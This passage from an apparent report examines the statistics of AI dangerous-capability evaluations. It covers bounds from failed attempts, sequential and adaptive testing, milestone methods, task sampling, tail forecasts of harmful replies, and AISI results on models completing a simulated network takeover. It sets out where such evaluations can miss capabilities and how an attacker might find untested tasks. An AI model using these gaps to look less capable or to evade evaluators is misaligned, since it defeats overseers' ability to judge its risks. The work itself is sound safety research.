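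The same difficulty affects a proposal by Colombi and colleagues to keep sampling until the upper bound on unseen categories falls to the threshold. Bonferroni's bound depends only on the number of samples, so the stopping point is fixed in advance and the guarantee still holds. Their refined bounds depend on the data, and a bound that is valid at each fixed sample size need not be valid at a size chosen because the bound had reached the threshold. Their simulations offer some reassurance, though not a proof, that the error stays under control in practice.

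The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in manufacturing, lets evaluators check the results after every attempt. They choose an acceptable success rate p1 as well as the threshold p0, and after s successes and f failures they calculate how much better p1 explains the results than p0 does:

L = (p1/p0)^s × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^f.

With p1 at one in 10,000 and p0 at 1%, each failure multiplies L by 1.01 and each success divides it by 100. The evaluators could pass a task when L reaches 20 and fail it when L falls to 1/1,000. Passing a task takes 302 straight failures, or 764 failures if there has been one success.

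For a task exactly at the threshold, each attempt multiplies L by an average of 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. A quantity that starts at 1, is never negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the risk of false certification is at most 5%, however often the evaluators look. By the same argument applied to 1/L, a task at the acceptable rate fails with probability at most 0.1%, so the chance of a false alarm among 50 tasks is at most 5%.

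At the acceptable rate, this test needs about 316 attempts per task on average, or 15,800 for the suite. That is a third fewer than the 23,650 needed by the fixed plan with one allowed success, and it is consistent with the reduction of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report. The reduction is relative to a plan that tolerates some successes. Even if every attempt fails, sequential testing needs about 299 attempts per task to certify. The reduction is far larger when the model is dangerous, because a task with a 30% success rate fails the test at the second success, after about seven attempts.

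The test assumes that attempts are independent and have the same success rate. Evaluators have to choose p1 beforehand. A poor choice doesn't weaken the 5% guarantee, but a true rate between p1 and p0 can leave a task undecided for a long time. Evaluators can set a maximum number of attempts and count any undecided task as a failure.

Stopping early also saves few attempts if they run in parallel, because most may have finished before anyone checks the results. Evaluators who run attempts in parallel would do better with a two-stage plan. They could make 350 attempts at a task and pass it if all of them fail. If exactly one succeeds, they could make 164 more and pass the task if all of those fail. This plan keeps the error just below 5%, passes the model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts about 94% of the time, and takes about 17,800 attempts on average.

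### Choosing which task to try next

Evaluators can also use early results to decide which tasks to attempt next. Statisticians study this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, ask how few samples are needed to decide whether the smallest of several means lies below a threshold. By symmetry, their results also apply to deciding whether the largest mean lies above a threshold.

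The answer depends on how hard it is to distinguish each success rate from the threshold, which they measure by

d(p, p0) = p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0)).

If some task has a success rate above the threshold, the minimum number of attempts is roughly proportional to 1/d(p_max, p0), and an ideal evaluator would spend nearly all of them on the task with the highest rate. If every task is below the threshold, each one needs its own attempts, and the minimum total is proportional to the sum of 1/d(p_i, p0) over all the tasks. With a threshold of 1%, a task with a success rate of 0.5% needs about 6.5 times as many attempts as a task with a rate of zero.

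Adaptive allocation can make it much faster to discover that a model is dangerous, but certifying that it is safe still takes many attempts. Suppose that in a suite of 50 tasks, one has a success rate of 30% and the rest have a rate of zero. Evaluators who finish testing each task before starting the next might make more than 14,600 attempts before they reach that one. If they instead cycle through the suite, making one attempt at each task per round, the second success comes after about 350 attempts, or sooner if they concentrate on any task that has produced a success. Kaufmann and colleagues also prove that even an optimal method has to try every option a certain number of times, so evaluators cannot skip any task.

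Evaluators don't know in advance which of the two situations they are in. Always trying the task with the highest upper bound works well if all tasks are safe, but makes too many attempts at harmless tasks if one is not. Thompson sampling, which picks each task with the probability that it has the highest success rate, has the opposite weakness, because it keeps returning to the task that looks most achievable and neglects the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues propose Murphy sampling, named after Murphy's law. The method assumes that at least one task's success rate is above the threshold, draws a plausible set of success rates on that assumption, and tries the task with the highest rate in the draw. They prove that its allocation of attempts approaches the ideal one in both situations.

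The proof concerns very small permitted errors, and the paper's experiments used normally distributed measurements rather than rare successes, so the gain in an AI evaluation could be much smaller. With alpha at 5% and a threshold of 1%, the paper's stopping rule would also need about 1,800 failures per task without a success, six times as many as the fixed plan. It needs the extra attempts because it allows stopping at any time and covers many kinds of data. The paper also calls its thresholds conservative, since its experiments produced no errors. For a task suite, it seems better to run Wald's test on each task and choose the order freely. The order doesn't affect the 5% guarantee, because every task still has to pass its own test.

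Their stopping rule requires a correction to conclude that some option has crossed the threshold, but not to conclude that none has, for the same reason that a whole-suite claim needs no correction. They also found that combining samples from several options can speed up finding a crossing. It cannot speed up certifying that no option has crossed, because the combined rate can be low even when one option's rate is high.

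### Milestones and expert help

Some methods try to get more information from each failure. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a dangerous task into milestones that the model must pass in order. Evaluators start the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, estimate its success rate there, and multiply the rates. A model that would almost never complete the whole task may still complete parts of it often enough to measure.

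Testing milestones separately could reduce the attempts needed for a suite of 50 tasks from 14,950 to 1,500. Suppose each task has two milestones, with success rates a and b, and one run at the task succeeds with probability ab. The probability that the model fails all n attempts at each milestone is ((1 − a)(1 − b))^n. For a task at the threshold, ab is 0.01, and this probability is largest when a and b are both 10%. It is then 0.9^(2n), which first falls below 5% at n = 15. Each task would therefore need 30 failed attempts instead of 299.

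This saving requires failure at both milestones. If the model always passes the first one, all the evidence has to come from the second, which again needs 299 failures. In practice, early steps such as downloading a program are often easy, and then the method saves only the time it would take to repeat them.

The saving also depends on the milestones being separate obstacles. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reanalyses a task from the original work in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, Google models from that period, each failed ten times at all four milestones. If success at each milestone is never more likely than it was in testing, whatever happened before, the 97.5% upper bound on the success rate of a complete run is 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600. If success at all four milestones could depend on the same hidden cause, Bishop and Povyakalo's bound is 9.2%, about what 40 failures at the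 whole task would give. The first bound is so much lower because of its assumption about the milestones, which the 40 failures do not test.

When an actor has many tries, the risk also depends on whether a failure destroys earlier progress. In the same reanalysis, if each failure sends the actor back to the start, the 40 failures are enough to bound the chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 tries at individual milestones. A computer-assisted proof extends this limit to 185. If the actor keeps every milestone passed, the limit is ten tries. The gap widens with the number of tries. For a million tries, a tolerated chance of 1 in 10,000 and four milestones, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean failures if progress is lost and 16 million if it is saved, so saved progress can cancel the whole benefit of dividing the task.

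Milestones can also bias the estimate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone method gives less variable estimates than repeated runs of the whole task, but underestimates the true success rate for many realistic tasks because its assumptions are too restrictive. A model may complete the steps in another order, skip one, or find a route the evaluators did not foresee. This error is dangerous for an inability claim because it makes the model look less capable than it is. The method is safest for tasks whose steps are unavoidable, such as creating a cryptocurrency wallet before generating an address in it.

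When a model makes no progress at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use a method called expert best-of-N. The model proposes N possible next actions, and a human expert picks the first in the list that seems to make progress. The model is supposedly closer to succeeding alone if the expert rarely has to go far down the list. To account for this help, the method multiplies the model's estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)) whenever the expert picks the i-th action.

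Each step therefore halves the estimate, even if the expert always picks the first action. A task with ten easy steps would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although the model might complete it every time without help. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated success on all their tasks, and did so more severely than milestones. They attributed this to the re-weighting. Its estimates therefore should not count as upper bounds. The expert's help may still be useful as elicitation, because a model that succeeds with a few hints could be dangerous to release to people who can supply them.

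### Pooling results across tasks

A hierarchical model can also reduce the number of attempts needed. It treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and uses it to improve the estimate for each task. This is sensible when the tasks are similar and the aim is to estimate most of them well, but risky when the aim is to find a task with an unusually high success rate.

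In the suite where the model solved one task three times in ten and failed all its other attempts, the average success rate was 0.6%. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 199 has a similar mean, 0.5%. If that is the common distribution, the estimated success rate for the task with three successes is (1 + 3)/(200 + 10), or 1.9%, with a 95% upper limit of 3.7%. That task's results alone give an estimate of 30% and an upper bound of 60.7%. Taking the other 49 tasks into account lowers the estimate almost to the average.

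Three successes on one task are hard to reconcile with such a narrow distribution, so a better statistical model would allow the rates to vary more. But if every attempt fails, there is no such evidence of variation. Suppose the AI model's true success rate is 10% on one task and zero on the other 49. With ten attempts per task, all 500 attempts fail 35% of the time. Treating the tasks as identical would then give an upper bound of 0.6% for each task, while treating them separately would give 25.9%. A hierarchical model gives a bound between these two, which depends mainly on how much the analyst expects the rates to vary, and 500 failures provide little evidence about that.

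There is good reason to expect exceptions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worse on average than the human baseline in tests of machine learning research. In two cases, however, its best result exceeded the best solutions written by human experts. The best of several runs depends partly on luck, so these results don't measure the model's typical performance, but they show how far above the average a user who retries might get.

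Pooling is more useful for planning. Evaluators can use a hierarchical model to choose which tasks to try first and how many successes to allow. Each task still has to pass on its own attempts, so if the model's assumptions are wrong, the evaluation needs more attempts but the bounds remain valid.

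## Dangerous tasks that the test suite leaves out

Even if evaluators make thousands of attempts at every task in a suite, someone who wants to cause harm can choose a task outside it. Let the task population be all the threat-relevant tasks open to a given kind of actor, and let p_all be the highest success rate among them. The suite is only part of the population, so p_all is at least as high as p_max, the highest rate in the suite, and may be much higher. A model could fail 299 times at each of 50 tasks and still complete a fifty-first task on every attempt. (Figures without a named source are again simple arithmetic.)

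Unless the developer can rely on a bottleneck task, it needs a separate reason to believe the model is no better at the untested tasks than at the tested ones.

### Lower bounds and missing tests

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better elicitation. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in a cybersecurity benchmark. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

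Evaluators may also fail to think of a dangerous task that the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genomic data might identify biological threats that humans miss, and nobody would have written a test for those.

Barnett and Thiergart deny that upper bounds are possible. This is too sweeping for a single task, since 299 straight failures do limit the model's success rate under a fixed setup, but it is much more convincing for p_all. They make a partial exception for people misusing an existing model. If evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, the evaluators' failure is evidence that attackers will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, and that evaluators would lose most of their advantage if the model's weights leaked. They also think it extremely likely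 that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model mathematically how missing tests affect such a lower bound. They place all dangerous capabilities on one scale of severity. If a model's true level is y, evaluators estimate it by the highest level at which any test detects a capability. Tests for levels above y always fail, so the estimate is never too high. How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity r(u), the rate at which tests at level u detect a danger that is really there. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

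F(x) = exp(−∫ from x to y of r(u) du),

because every test between x and y has to miss.

If the sensitivity is 2 per unit of severity at every level, the estimate falls short of the true level by half a unit on average. If nobody has written tests for levels between 6 and 8, and the true level is 8, the estimate cannot exceed 6 and falls short by 2.5 units on average. Making the tests below level 6 ten times as sensitive would reduce the average shortfall only to 2.05. If the true level is 9, with the same gap in the tests, those above level 8 detect the danger 86% of the time, but otherwise the estimate drops below 6.

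Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They acknowledge that the sensitivity is hard to measure. The single scale is also a strong simplification, because a model may be good at hacking but know little biology, so there can be gaps in many areas at once. They estimate the severity of what a model can do rather than its success rate, but p_max falls short of p_all for the same reason.

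### Drawing tasks at random

A developer can learn something about untested tasks by choosing the tested ones at random. Suppose it has a list of the whole population, such as a catalogue of 10,000 known software flaws where each task is to exploit one of them. It draws 59 tasks from the list and finds that none is within reach. Assume for now that a test reveals without error whether a task is within reach. If 5% of the population were within reach, the chance of drawing 59 tasks without finding one would be

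0.95^59 = 4.8%.

If 5% of the tasks in the population were within the model's reach, a random sample of 59 tasks would have a 4.8% chance of including none of them. With 58 tasks, the chance would be 5.1%. If the model fails all 59, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the tasks in the population are within reach. This is the same calculation as for n failed attempts, with tasks in place of attempts. Showing that less than 1% are within reach takes 299 tasks, and showing that less than 0.1% are takes 2,995. The size of the population makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of it.

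The statistician S. S. Wilks published the rule in 1941. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* describes his equation as giving the sample size needed for the extremes of a sample to enclose a desired proportion of any continuous population with a specified probability. For success rates, this means that if 59 tasks are chosen at random, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the tasks in the population have a higher rate than the most achievable of the 59.

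Nuclear engineers use the rule when they simulate reactor accidents. They may have to show, for instance, that the fuel rods stay below 1,200 °C if the reactor loses coolant. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so they draw them at random for each simulation and report the highest temperature from 59 simulations. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes the approach as common in the industry but often overly cautious. In one of its tests, the true 95th percentile was 1.645 and the formula gave 2.313, which is 41% too high. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulations.

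The rule doesn't bound the highest possible temperature, even though engineers report the highest of 59. Up to 5% of simulations could be hotter than the reported temperature, and the rule doesn't limit how much hotter. That may be acceptable for a reactor, since nobody picks the conditions under which a pipe breaks, but an attacker can pick a task from the remaining 5%.

### More tasks or more attempts

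In practice, evaluators cannot tell without error whether a task is within reach, because a model may fail every attempt at a task it sometimes solves. Suppose they draw K tasks at random, make n attempts at each, and see no successes. Let s be the share of the population on which the model's success rate is at least t. The bound on s takes three steps:

1. A randomly drawn task has a success rate of at least t with probability s, and in that case all n attempts fail with probability at most (1 − t)^n.
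2. The chance that a drawn task goes unsolved is therefore at most 1 − s + s(1 − t)^n, or 1 − s(1 − (1 − t)^n).
3. All K tasks go unsolved with at most the K-th power of this probability. If that is below alpha, s is too large to be consistent with the results.

Solving for s gives the upper bound

s ≤ (1 − alpha^(1/K)) / (1 − (1 − t)^n).

When n is very large, the denominator is close to 1 and the bound is the one from Wilks's rule. The next table applies the formula with t = 1% and alpha = 5%. Every row uses about 17,640 attempts, all of them failures.

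| Tasks drawn | Attempts per task | Bound on the share of the population at 1% or more | Bound on the highest success rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 299 | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 176 | 100 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 588 | 30 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,764 | 10 | 1.8% | 25.9% |
| 17,641 | 1 | 1.7% | 95% |

Spreading the attempts over more tasks lets the developer make a stronger claim about the population of tasks, but a weaker one about the tasks it tested. The first claim gets stronger because an attempt at a new task might reveal one the model can do, while the 299th attempt at a task it cannot do adds almost nothing. The gain levels off once the number of attempts per task falls to about ten, because the bound is then roughly 3/(K × n × t), which depends on the total number of attempts and hardly at all on how the evaluators divide them.

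The comparison leaves out the cost of writing tasks, and counting it would favour smaller suites. At the leaderboard's $1.84 a run, 100 attempts cost $184. If writing each new task cost the same, the best plan for t = 1% would be about 114 attempts per task. If each task took $5,000 of an expert's time, the best plan would be about 344 attempts per task.

The formula also works when the model solves a few tasks, as long as the evaluators replace the numerator with the exact Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of tasks solved at least once. If the model solved three of the 1,764 tasks, the bound on s would rise from 1.8% to 4.6%.

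### When someone looks for the exception

If the population contains 10,000 tasks, 1.8% of them is still 180, and an attacker needs only one. Worse, evaluators could miss tasks that the model completes every time. If there were 15 such tasks among the 10,000, a random sample of 1,764 different tasks would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. To have a 95% chance of including one particular task, evaluators would have to test 9,500 of the 10,000. Random sampling is therefore a very inefficient way to bound p_all.

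One reply is that an attacker also has to search for the exception. If the model succeeds 1% of the time on 180 tasks and never on the rest, an attacker who tries tasks at random needs about 5,600 tries on average, costing about $10,200 at $1.84 a run. But if the model always completes 15 tasks, random search finds one after about 625 tries, for $1,150. The evaluators would have spent about $32,500 to establish their bound.

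Attackers also do not need to search at random, since they can start with tasks that resemble the model's known strengths. Barnett and Thiergart lend the reply some support by noting that a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to act without the model than to invest in drawing out its capabilities, but they expect this to change if models exceed human abilities or make large-scale automated attacks possible.

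Another reply is that evaluators should have experts analyse the threat and select the dangerous tasks most likely to be achievable, rather than choose tasks at random. If the selection includes the most achievable dangerous task, p_max equals p_all, and a bound on one also applies to the other.

This depends on the experts' judgement, and no number of attempts can make up for a task they overlooked. Suppose they include the most achievable task nine times in ten. A 95% bound on p_max would then cover p_all at least 85% of the time, since either the experts or the bound can be wrong. Even unlimited attempts at each task would raise that guarantee only to 90%. Nobody knows how often experts actually include the most achievable task, and the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest that human ideas of difficulty are an uncertain guide.

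Developers can combine the two methods by letting experts choose the suite and then drawing a random sample from the tasks they rejected. If a sampled task is easier for the model than everything in the suite, the experts' judgement is unreliable. If none of 59 sampled tasks is easier, and the measurements are good, then developers can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the rejected tasks are easier than the easiest in the suite. This checks how well the experts choose from a list of tasks, but it doesn't cover tasks that nobody has thought of.

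The overlap between two independent teams' lists of dangerous tasks gives a rough estimate of how many tasks both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 40 tasks, another lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 tasks, or 30%. If its 30 tasks are also 30% of all dangerous tasks, there are about 100 in total. The two lists cover 58 different tasks, so about 42 are on neither. Colombi and colleagues mention that programmers use such recapture methods to decide when to stop looking for bugs. The estimate is likely to be too low here, because people with similar training tend to think of the same attacks and overlook the same ones.

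### When the number of tasks has no limit

Bonferroni's correction and random sampling from a list both require a definite set of tasks, but the number of harmful things one could ask a model to do may be unlimited. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of categories is unlimited, the number of samples and the confidence level alone are not enough to give a useful upper bound on the unseen categories.

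Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on each of 3,000 tasks and evaluators make ten attempts at each. A given task goes unsolved with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that at least one goes unsolved is 95%. Any bound below 50% would be wrong 95% of the time. With enough tasks, the same thing happens at a success rate of 90% or 99%, so no fixed bound below 100% is safe.

They escape this result by using the data, together with the assumption that the probabilities of all the categories add up to a finite number S. This is the average number of categories that appear in one sample. In their application to cancer genetics, it would be the average number of different mutations in a tumour. Their bound rests on a short argument, in which u is the candidate bound, p_j is the probability of category j, and r is any number greater than 1:

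1. If some unseen category has a probability above u, then the sum of p_j^r over all unseen categories is above u^r.
2. A category goes unseen in n samples with probability (1 − p_j)^n, so the expected value of that sum is the total of p_j^r (1 − p_j)^n over all categories.
3. Each term is p_j times p_j^(r − 1) (1 − p_j)^n. Let M be the largest value the second factor can take, which it reaches at p_j = (r − 1)/(n + r − 1). The expected value is then at most S × M.
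4. A quantity that is never negative exceeds u^r with probability at most its expected value divided by u^r. Setting S × M/u^r equal to alpha gives u = (S × M/alpha)^(1/r).

Nobody knows S, so Colombi and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the average number of categories seen per sample. They choose r to make u small. For 1,000 samples with an average of two categories in each, the 95% bound on the probability of any unseen category is about 0.9%. They also prove that no valid method can do substantially better in general, because the bound cannot shrink faster than about (ln n − ln ln n)/n. In the tumour data, their bound was always below 5%, and it was close to 1% for breast cancer.

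The method assumes that categories appear independently of each other and with the same probability in every sample. It also assumes that each sample reveals every category present in it, and this is the main obstacle to using the method for dangerous tasks. Sequencing a tumour can reveal any mutation in it, but an attempt at one task doesn't show whether the model would have completed another, so an untested task can't be counted as a category that failed to appear. If evaluators could try every task in each of n rounds and saw no successes, they wouldn't need this method, because they could use the earlier bound of about 3/n on the sum of the success rates.

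The method might suit open-ended tests better. Evaluators could give an agent access to a practice network, set it a general goal and record which kinds of attack it completes in each run. The bound would then put an upper limit on how often further runs would produce a new kind of attack, though a person who asks for that attack specifically could succeed more often.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

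One way to estimate the highest success rate among many untested tasks is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues apply it to prompts, which they call queries. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one response to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries drawn at random. They want to forecast this risk for a large n from far fewer evaluation queries.

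They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases with p but spreads out the very small values. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line at the top end:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast for n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability. In this hypothetical example, the line passes exactly through the two measured values.

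| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query in this many exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both since superseded, and their base models. They compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

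| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, so a true risk of 0.01% might be forecast as 0.5% or 0.0002%. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Large errors matter most for a safety claim, especially when the forecast is too low.

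The method did better in some other experiments. In one, the researchers sampled many responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured how often they contained useful instructions, whatever the wording. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten. The researchers also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions, under system prompts that gave it different jobs and personalities. The average error in the forecast probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

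These forecasts come closer than Wilks's rule to the quantity that matters for an inability claim. The worst-query risk is what an attacker would achieve by picking the best of n queries drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. But the forecast estimates the value that one query in n exceeds, and the highest of n random queries exceeds that value about 63% of the time, so the forecast is not an upper confidence bound. A cautious developer could read the forecast line at 20n queries instead, which would lower that chance to about 5% if the line were exactly right.

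The forecast does not cover an attacker who writes a different kind of query. Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and they did not study how accurate the forecasts remain when the queries change.

### When the line gives the wrong answer

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify the most serious cause of error in the forecasts as a rare kind of input that is missing from the evaluation. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusually effective trick, an evaluation of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of them, and the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary queries. A straight line extended from those scores to a million queries can be far too low, because about 100 of the million will use the trick. Gaps in a task suite cause the same problem, and drawing the tasks at random doesn't prevent it if the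 missing kind is rare enough.

The true relationship may also be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Chance variation in the ten highest scores adds further error. When the line is fitted in the usual way, this error tends to make forecasts too high, which may help explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum found a much less reassuring pattern with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability of a model's reply beginning with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about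 60.

A small sample also makes it hard to tell whether the fitted curve is right. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how quickly very toxic outputs become rarer as toxicity increases. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change this tail shape by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou would have reported. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot data had nevertheless passed a standard test of fit. The pilot used the 100 highest scores in each condition, whereas Jones and colleagues fit their line to ten. Zhou compared tail shapes rather than forecasting maxima, but both depend on a few extreme values.

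### From queries to agent tasks

Most of this work concerns single replies to prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on an agent that moves through a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps, which they believe is its first use outside language models. They designed the test so that the forecast would usually fail. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so an evaluation of 96 layouts had only about a 13% chance of including one, while the 1,920 layouts used to check the forecast included about three on average.

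Training the agent so that forecasts of its worst performance became more accurate reduced their squared error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. Such training may make a deployed system easier to assess, but it does little to support a claim of inability, because someone with access to the model's weights might be able to undo it.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) examines rare failures in language-model agents that do multi-step work. It scores the risk of each step and plots the score reached at each level of rarity, to compare safety methods by their worst steps instead of their average ones. The curves describe steps the researchers observed, so a claim about far more runs would still require extrapolation.

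The greatest practical difficulty with agent tasks is measuring small success rates, because they can't be calculated directly for a cyberattack as they can for a fixed answer. A task with no observed successes has no usable score, since an estimated success rate of zero converts to minus infinity. In the hypothetical suite where the model solved one task three times, 49 of the 50 tasks have no usable score, and the one that remains isn't enough to fit a line.

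Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use fewer samples to estimate the probability of harmful replies. They alter the model's internal activations to make it more willing to answer, then weight each reply according to how likely the original model was to give it. They could then estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they report that such estimates can predict the worst case among unseen queries. The method works less well when the model lacks a skill, such as breaking into a computer, because making it more willing to answer doesn't teach it the skill. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless changes of wording could alter the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one wording of a task may not hold for another.

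Without a shortcut of this kind, evaluators have to keep running tasks until they succeed. If the ten most achievable tasks in a suite each had a success rate of 0.01%, getting one success on each would take about 100,000 runs in total. At $1.84 a run, that would cost $184,000 and still give only a rough estimate of each rate.

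## What published evaluations support when read task by task

Published evaluations often make only five or ten attempts per task, far fewer than it takes to show that a task is out of reach. It is therefore not surprising that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found too little data behind several widely cited negative results. Some evaluations from 2026 nevertheless give enough detail to work out what they support. (Bounds and other figures without a named source are again simple arithmetic.)

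### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten runs. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten.

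The table gives the one-sided bounds for runs of up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

| Model | Runs | Completions | 95% upper bound on the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 10 | 6 | 85.0% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 10 | 3 | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
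| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 each | 0 | 45.1% each |

Opus 4.6 might therefore have been able to take over the network in a quarter of its runs. The six models that never finished failed 40 full-length runs between them. Those failures bound the six models' average completion rate, weighted by number of runs, at 7.2%. They don't bound the best model's rate that tightly, for the same reason that a suite's average doesn't bound its most achievable task.

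The results also don't prove that Mythos Preview finishes more often than Opus 4.6. If both models had the same completion rate and three of their 20 combined runs succeeded, all three would come from Mythos Preview 10.5% of the time. The newer checkpoint's improvement from three completions to six is weaker evidence, since chance would produce a difference at least that large in its favour about 18% of the time.

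The number of steps completed provides more evidence that the models differ, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can finish. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs reached all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. A model that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the rest would also average 16.

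Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs of up to ten million tokens and five of up to 100 million. Fifteen failures would give a tighter bound than five, at 18.1%, but only for an attacker limited to ten million tokens. AISI found that models kept making progress as the token budget grew, and expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million.

The simulated network has no active defenders, and the evaluation doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore cautions that success there doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended system. This simplification helps support an inability claim, because a model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over the same network when it is defended.

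Evaluators could afford to test for a lower completion rate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Running 299 attempts would therefore cost about $25,400 for Opus 4.6 and $356 for V4-Pro, and if every attempt failed, the upper bound on the completion rate would fall to 1%. If only ten attempts had been run and all had failed, a completion by Opus 4.6 might still cost an attacker as little as $328 on average.

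### A failure without a number of attempts

AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, represents the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete it, but did not give the number of attempts, which is needed to bound the success rate. One failed attempt would leave the rate anywhere up to 95%, and ten would leave it anywhere up to 25.9%.

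The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI was right to be cautious, since the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May. The newer checkpoint may have been better, but if the April result came from ten attempts, the older one might also have had a fair chance of succeeding and been unlucky.

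### Averages over groups of tasks

AISI also tests models on shorter tasks that each require a particular skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in websites. In July 2026, it compared open and closed models on 70 of these tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It published the average success rate at each of four difficulty levels, which contained 18, 25, 19 and 8 tasks. Averages are suitable for measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones, which was the purpose of the comparison.

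The same averages can't support a claim about the most achievable task. Suppose a model succeeds in two of the 40 attempts at the eight expert tasks, an average of 5%. The highest of the eight upper bounds is 66% if the successes are on different tasks and 81% if both are on the same task. A reader who sees only the average can't tell which bound applies. Even if all 40 attempts fail, the upper bound is 7.2% for the average success rate and 45.1% for the highest.

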